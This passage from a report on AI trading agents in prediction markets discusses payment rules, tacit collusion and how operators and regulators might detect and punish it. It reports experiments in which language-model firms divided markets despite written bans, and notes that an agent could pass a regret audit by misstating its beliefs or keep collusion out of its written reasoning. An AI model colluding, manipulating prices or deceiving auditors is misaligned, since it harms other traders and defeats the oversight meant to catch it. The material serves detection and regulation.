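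A contest can solve this by paying for each forecast according to how much it improves on the one before it. A earns 0.01 for moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.70, and B earns nothing for repeating it. The LMSR does much the same with a logarithmic score instead of a quadratic one. However, if B sees A's forecast early and submits it first, B earns the 0.01 and A earns nothing. This rule therefore stops late copying but encourages front-running.

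A contest can instead pay each agent for how much worse the combined forecast would be without that agent's forecast. If the combined forecast is a simple average and only A and C take part, it is 0.65, and its expected Brier score is 0.0025 above the lowest possible score. C's forecast alone would score 0.0100 above the lowest, so A's contribution is worth 0.0075.

When B adds its copy, the average rises to 0.667. Removing either A or B would return it to 0.65, so each now earns about 0.0014. B earns little from copying, but A's pay falls by more than 80%. If the contest dropped duplicate forecasts before averaging, both agents would earn nothing, because removing either one wouldn't change the average. The formula doesn't account for who did the research, so A still needs secrecy or a reliable record of who forecast first.

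Paying agents for what they add to the combined forecast is more useful against correlated errors. An agent that runs on the same model as everyone else will usually add little and so earn little, which gives its operator a reason to find different data or a different model.

### Numerai's contribution score

Numerai, an American hedge fund, has applied this idea to forecasts of which shares will do best. Entrants in its tournament stake cryptocurrency on their forecasts, and Numerai combines the forecasts into a "Meta Model" that gives more weight to those with larger stakes. Its Meta Model Contribution score measures what a forecast adds to that combination.

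The calculation first removes the part of an entrant's forecasts f that simply follows the Meta Model's forecasts m. It then compares what is left with the shares' actual results y. In simplified form, for n shares:

remainder: r = f − βm, where β = Σfm / Σm²

contribution = Σry / n

Suppose the Meta Model scores four shares 1, 1, −1 and −1, and an entrant scores them 2, 0, 0 and −2. Then β is 1, which leaves a remainder of 1, −1, 1 and −1. If the shares' results relative to the average are 2, 0, 1 and −3, the entrant's contribution is 6/4, or 1.5. If each result had the opposite sign, the contribution would be −1.5. An entrant that copies the Meta Model has no remainder, so its contribution is zero whatever the results.

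Copying another entrant can still pay, because that entrant's forecasts may differ from the Meta Model's. But each copier's stake pulls the Meta Model towards the copied forecasts, which shrinks that difference for everyone who uses them.

How this payment affects the quality of Numerai's combined forecast is uncertain. The fund's returns can't isolate the effect, since they also depend on market conditions, new data and better models. A convincing test would randomly assign similar entrants to be paid with or without the contribution score, then compare how much each group improved the combined forecast.

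### Rewards for noise and contrarianism

A contest that pays for being different, whether or not the difference proves right, encourages agents to disagree for the sake of it. Suppose it adds a bonus of k times the squared distance from the crowd forecast c to the usual Brier reward. If k is below 1 and the limits of 0 and 1 don't get in the way, an agent that believes the probability is q does best by reporting:

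p = c + (q − c)/(1 − k)

If the crowd forecast is 0.60 and k = 0.5, an agent that believes the probability is 0.70 should report 0.80. The bonus leads it to report twice its actual disagreement with the crowd. If k is above 1, agents do best by reporting 0 or 1.

Paying only for improvement avoids this, but the contest must also penalize entrants who make the forecast worse. Suppose the market price of 0.60 is exactly right and an uninformed agent reports 0.70. Its Alpha is 0.07 if the event happens and −0.13 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.01. If the contest counts negative scores as zero, the average becomes +0.042, so the agent can profit by adding noise. Numerai takes part of an entrant's stake when the entrant's score is negative, which makes this strategy costly.

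Agents may also try to make the benchmark worse. Suppose the best bid is 0.50 and the best ask is 0.70, so a contest records the midpoint, 0.60, as the market price. An agent that believes the true probability is 0.70 could offer a few shares at 0.52 just before the deadline. This would lower the midpoint to 0.51 and raise the expected Alpha of a 0.70 forecast from 0.01 to 0.036. If someone accepts the offer, the agent sells those shares for less than it believes they are worth. Using heavily traded questions or the average price over several hours would make this manipulation harder.

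### Collusion through prices

Batching and secrecy don't prevent tacit collusion that relies only on public prices. The algorithms that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied traded in something close to a sealed batch auction, and so did Koulouris and Campajola's two agents. In both studies, agents needed only the published price to respond when a rival traded more aggressively.

Payment rules don't remove the problem either. Agents paid to improve a public price may still gain by agreeing to correct it slowly. Hiding past prices would disrupt retaliation, but people could no longer use the market as a live forecast. It also wouldn't reduce over-pruning, which doesn't depend on past prices.

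## How can a market that hides identities and reasoning be policed?

Secrecy protects dishonest traders as well as honest ones. If agent A can hide its name and plans from a copier, it can also hide a scheme with another agent, B, to hold back their orders. Other traders would see only anonymous trades and a price that moves too slowly, and the public could not tell whether the two accounts had one owner.

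The usual solution is to hide information from rival traders but not from the market's operator. The operator records who owns each account and what orders it placed, a regulator can demand those records, and the public sees them after a delay. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, already relies on this arrangement. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets* quotes the CFTC calling exchanges the "front-line regulators" of their own markets.

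Kalshi has acted in this role. Katten's *Know the Outcome?* describes two cases in which Kalshi disciplined traders who allegedly knew or controlled an outcome, then published details after closing its investigations. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Enforcement Advisory on Prediction Market Trading* reports that one trader, a candidate for governor, allegedly placed $200 trades on his own candidacy. Such cases are simpler than collusion between agents because knowing who placed the trade is enough to see what was wrong with it.

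An operator with full access could also misuse it. American law bars exchange employees from trading on non-public information they learn at work, as Greenberg Traurig's *Prediction Markets* explains. An operator can add its own safeguards, such as recording every time an employee opens a trader's file.

Access to records is also of little use if nobody examines them. In August 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed firms that trade by algorithm with their own money. Some lacked the resources to investigate market abuse alerts promptly, and some had not made clear who was responsible for their trading controls, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

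### How long should the delay be?

An operator can publish a trade once rivals can no longer profit from seeing it. If a question opens in the morning and resolves in the evening, the operator can publish the traders' names and any sealed reasoning that night.

A continuous market needs a longer delay. Suppose agent A buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days. If the operator publishes each trade after 24 hours, rivals learn of the first purchase on day 2 and can trade ahead of most of the later ones. A ten-day delay hides every purchase until A has finished buying. But if A plans to sell before the event, rivals could still see its position and sell first.

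The operator could instead wait to publish until A has closed its position or the question has resolved. A could delay publication by keeping a single share, so this rule would need a time limit, such as 90 days. Reasoning may need to stay secret longer than trades, because a method that worked in one market may be useful in the next.

Publishing names can also help a cartel check whether its members have cheated. In the earlier example, a trader earns 3 when it cheats, 2 when everyone colludes and 1 when they compete. Suppose the traders meet on a new question every day and can detect cheating only from the published names. If they can punish a cheat L days after it starts, the cartel lasts only if:

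δ^L ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.50

As before, δ is the weight a trader puts on the next day's profit. If the operator publishes names before the next question, L is 1 and δ must be at least 0.50. With a two-week delay, δ must be at least 0.95. A one-day question that repeats may therefore need a delay of weeks, even though a few hours would protect each position.

A longer delay is only a partial defence. Firms that expect to stay in the market may value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, and the price may reveal cheating immediately. The public also has to wait longer to discover abuse, so the operator's own checks become more important.

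### Testing for retaliation

High profits alone don't prove collusion, as the earlier experiments showed. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) propose three behavioural criteria for distinguishing collusion from other causes of high prices. They simulated four power generators whose algorithms learned how far above cost to bid. Each algorithm saw its own output, its own profit and the prices across the network, but not its rivals' bids.

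The researchers trained the algorithms in 18 versions of the market, varying demand, differences in cost and the limits on transmission lines. They then selected three versions with high prices, fairly stable behaviour and an opportunity for at least one generator to gain by changing its bid. They applied these criteria:

- **Punishment of deviation.** The researchers force one generator to maximise its immediate profit. If the others are colluding, they should lower their bids for a while, reduce the cheat's profit and then return to their old bids.
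- **Dependence on memory and patience.** The researchers retrain the algorithms with little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Collusion should be harder to learn, so prices should fall.
- **Temptation followed by loss.** Each generator in turn switches to its most profitable immediate response. The first to switch should gain initially but end up with less than it earned before.

Two versions, both with low demand, met the first and last criteria. In one of them, two generators punished the cheat while a third barely reacted. Prices were also high in the remaining version, but no generator retaliated, so the researchers attribute those prices to market power created by the transmission limits.

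The results for memory and patience are less clear. The criterion predicted that bids would fall after retraining, but they did not do so consistently. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou still count the results as support in the two low-demand versions because retaliation disappeared. They conclude that both retaliation and market power kept prices high there. The two positive cases are weak evidence of how common collusion is, because the researchers tested only the most suspicious versions.

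Tran and Yu make the forced-deviation test more precise by using paired copies of a running market. Agents told to punish deviations reacted clearly when they could see each other's orders, but showed no detectable reaction when they saw only the total order flow. Hiding individual orders may therefore both weaken a cartel and make it harder to observe.

A seller that cuts its price after a rival does may be competing normally rather than punishing the rival. In the pricing game that Tran and Yu used, a seller that maximizes only its current profit matches 29% to 44% of a rival's cut. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, forced price changes on 100 trained pairs of sellers in the same kind of game. When one seller cut its price by about 0.157, the other cut its own by 0.057, or 36% as much. Banerjee calls this punishment, but a seller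 maximizing only its current profit would respond with a cut of about the same size.

Banerjee also found that a price cut lost money once the seller's later profits were counted. Tran and Yu warn that this measure, too, poorly distinguishes retaliation from ordinary competition when prices start near a cartel's level. A tester should also force price rises, because some learning algorithms punish those as well. Such an algorithm may be reacting to any change rather than protecting a high price.

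### What data the tests need

Copying a market requires the agents' software, notes and histories, and control over the random choices in their replies. Tran and Yu could reproduce 94% to 98% of replies from models on their own servers, but only 23% to 45% from models they reached through OpenAI's service. They averaged over many tests to deal with the extra noise. A market operator usually has none of the agents' software. It could require a working copy of each agent before entry, but anyone who obtained that copy could predict the agent's trades.

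If an agent can't be copied, investigators can build a replica of its market or compare deviations across similar real markets, though the results are less certain than those from testing a copy. They should also vary the size and length of the deviation, since some agents may ignore a brief, small one and punish a larger one.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) audits one seller's records, which avoids the need to copy agents. For each price the seller charged, the audit estimates how much more the seller would have earned by charging one other price every time it charged that one. The largest total gain from such replacements is the seller's "calibrated regret". A competitive seller should have little regret because it already responds well to its market.

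In the earlier trading example, cartel member A could have earned another 7.8 per period by deviating from the cartel's strategy, so its regret is 7.8. Traders that compete have zero regret. The audit would also flag algorithms that trade cautiously after bad luck, even though they never retaliate.

A trader could pass the audit by lying about its beliefs. If A claims that it valued the asset at 1.75 instead of 2, its cartel order of 125 units becomes the best response to B's 125, and its regret falls to zero. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with sellers' costs. Some algorithms that charged high prices passed the audit when it allowed for costs far above the real ones. An operator could check a trader's claimed estimates against many outcomes, but a trader whose estimates are too cautious may have made an honest mistake.

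| Test | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search for high profits | Trades, prices and a competitive benchmark | Many innocent explanations |
| Forced deviation | Working copies of the agents and market | May miss retaliation against other kinds of deviation |
| Retraining without memory or patience | Training software and a market simulator | Prices may stay high for other reasons |
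| Successive best responses | Market rules, current orders, and each agent's costs or information | Depends on accurate estimates of those costs or beliefs |
| Regret audit | One trader's actions and results, the odds of its possible actions, and its likely costs or beliefs | A trader can misstate its costs or beliefs |

The original regret audit worked only if a seller had some chance of charging each possible price. The 2025 version drops this requirement by making the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never tried.

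An agent's written reasoning may fail to reveal collusion, so investigators should not treat an innocent-looking log as proof of innocence.

### Written bans and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways operators might try to prevent collusion, telling agents that it is forbidden and imposing automatic penalties. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and higher total output lowered the price. Each firm could make one product more cheaply, so they could restrict competition by dividing the products between them. The firms could not message each other.

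The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matching and mixed pairs. They ran each of three conditions 90 times:

- **No rules.** Each firm tried to maximise profit.
- **Written prohibition.** The prompt banned collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms.
- **Enforced rules.** Software watched output and market shares, then issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Firms received a notice each round about their status and how to improve it.

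Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms that stopped dividing the market could earn credits to reduce their penalties.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4, based on how much more the firms specialised and how much more concentrated each product's market was than under competition. A score of 3 means strong evidence of collusion, and 4 means severe collusion.

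| Condition | Average score | Strong or severe | Severe | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% | $79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% | $66,815 |

Enforced rules worked much better than the written prohibition and lowered the average score for all six pairings. The prohibition reduced the score for two Grok firms from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two GPT-5 Mini firms from 2.93 to 3.60. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, however, an instruction to avoid collusion sharply lowered GPT-5 Mini's prices, so the effect of a ban may depend on its wording and on the market.

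The system warned or penalised firms in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Because the firms did not obey the enforced rules from the start, some of the fall in profit may have come from the fines.

The score also relies on the same patterns that the software penalised, so firms could have learned to spread their output across both products without competing harder in other ways. They received detailed notices as well as fines, so the experiment can't show how much the fines contributed. A version with notices but no fines would help separate their effects.

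Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a penalty deters collusion if the penalty multiplied by the chance of imposing it is at least the profit from colluding. In the trading example, each cartel member gains about 6.9 a period, so if the operator catches it 10% of the time, the penalty must be at least 69. An honest trader who was falsely accused would lose the same amount. False accusations are a real risk in a prediction market, where agents may specialise in politics or sport because they know the subject, without planning to divide the market.

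Banerjee tested a remedy that does not require an operator to identify colluders. Buyers committed some of their purchases in advance to a seller that cut its price enough, which protected that seller from retaliation for a while. Average prices fell from 11.75% to 6.23% above the competitive level. The closest equivalent in trading might be to guarantee some customers' orders to a market maker that narrows its spread, though Banerjee tested only a market for goods.

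### When is coordination illegal?

Economists disagree about whether learned coordination counts as collusion, but its legality is a separate question. A violation of competition law generally requires some form of contact or agreement between rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act's main prohibition covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Hartline and colleagues explain that collusion without communication is not illegal under current US legal theory.

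Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice doesn't require a full agreement, but rivals must knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A firm may watch the market and adapt to what its rivals do. The UK's Competition Act uses the same basic test. These laws are therefore hard to apply to algorithms that learn to punish one another through public prices, while agents that message each other their plans are easier to prosecute.

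Companies can also communicate through shared software. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its pricing software let landlords share confidential information and align rents. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* says the hotels allegedly shared sensitive information through CoStar's pricing tool. A trading platform could face a similar accusation if its ready-made agents used one customer's private plans to guide another's orders.

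The CMA is also looking at agents that coordinate without human direction, including agents that exchange pricing signals or coordinate bids, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*. Breaches can bring fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026). The European Commission is conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing, as Slaughter and May's *CMA offers guidance on mitigating algorithm risks* reports. These cases may clarify how much contact the law requires when software does the coordinating.

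### Manipulation and front-running

Market-abuse law can apply even without an agreement between rivals. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 prohibits intentional or reckless fraud and manipulation, including some trading on confidential information. The agency's enforcement director, David Miller, rejected the idea that prediction markets are exempt from insider-trading law, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Warns Against Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* (2026).

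A broker that trades ahead of a customer's confidential order misuses information the customer entrusted to it. A model provider that traded on a customer's prompt might also breach a duty, depending partly on its contract. An agent that reads an order in a public blockchain queue probably has a stronger defence, because nobody gave it the information in confidence.

The CFTC is still developing its approach to prediction markets. Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that on 12 March 2026 the agency asked exchanges to consult regulators before opening contracts that may be vulnerable to manipulation. It also sought public comment on possible rules, including how exchanges should monitor trading, according to Akin. In testimony to Congress in April, the CFTC's chairman, Selig (2026), claimed exclusive federal authority over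 these markets, which some state officials dispute.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and the UK's version of it prohibit orders that give misleading signals or push a price to an artificial level. For people who execute orders, inside information can include a client's pending order, so the rules also cover front-running by brokers. They apply to financial instruments, so they may not cover a prediction market that national law treats as gambling.

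The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, has issued a non-binding briefing on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading, with a section on AI. Firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Each strategy must also be testable and distinguishable from others, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Both requirements could be hard to meet if a language-model agent changes its approach after a prompt or model update.

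UK rules require firms that trade by algorithm to assess their compliance every year, test their systems under stress and keep a "kill switch" that can cancel all unexecuted orders, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. These duties apply to regulated firms, so they don't directly cover an individual who connects a homemade agent to a retail account.

### Who answers for an agent's trades?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies behind it. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". Pinsent Masons explains that this applies even when another company supplied the agent. The guidance concerns consumer law, but it shows that a British regulator will not accept the agent's independence as a defence.

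Trading cases can be harder because several parties may influence one order. A customer chooses the goal, a broker supplies the agent and a model provider updates the model. If the agent manipulates a price, investigators need to find out which of them caused or ignored the problem and, under Rule 180.1, show at least recklessness. An owner who keeps running an agent after repeated warnings would be easier to hold responsible than one who had no reason to expect the trade.

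The FCA's Mills Review relies on existing duties to consumers and on senior managers' personal responsibility rather than proposing AI-specific rules, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. The article also says at least ten brokers and software vendors connected agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026, before any regulator had written rules specifically for the practice.

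### Should markets register agents?

A register could record each agent's owner, accounts, model version and supplier. Investigators could then tell whether ten accounts belonged to one person, whether a suspicious change followed a software update, and whom to contact when an agent had to be stopped. A-Team Insight points out that market surveillance relies on identifying actors, communications and intent, which is harder with autonomous agents.

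Tomašev and colleagues propose permanent cryptographic identities and activity records that nobody can alter, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Like a wallet address, such an identity would show only that the same key signed two trades. An operator would still have to check who owns each key and investigate accounts that share funds or software.

Privacy is a serious objection, since a register linked to trades and reasoning would reveal people's finances and valuable strategies. Ko and colleagues, whom Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite, warn that privacy law can limit central records and that separate organisations may have no authority they all trust. A public register would also remove much of the protection against copying that anonymity gives traders.

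Registration could also reduce competition. Hobbyists may stop trading if they have to document every model update, which a large firm can do easily, and collusion would be easier with fewer independent traders. Dishonest owners could register false details or move to a venue that doesn't require registration.

An operator could reduce these drawbacks by keeping the register private and asking only for each agent's owner, accounts and current model at entry. Owners could keep detailed prompts and logs themselves and give the operator a hash of each new version. In an investigation, the operator could demand the files and use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them. This would reduce the amount of sensitive material held in one place. An owner could still lose the files or refuse to hand them over, so the rules would need a penalty for failing to produce them.
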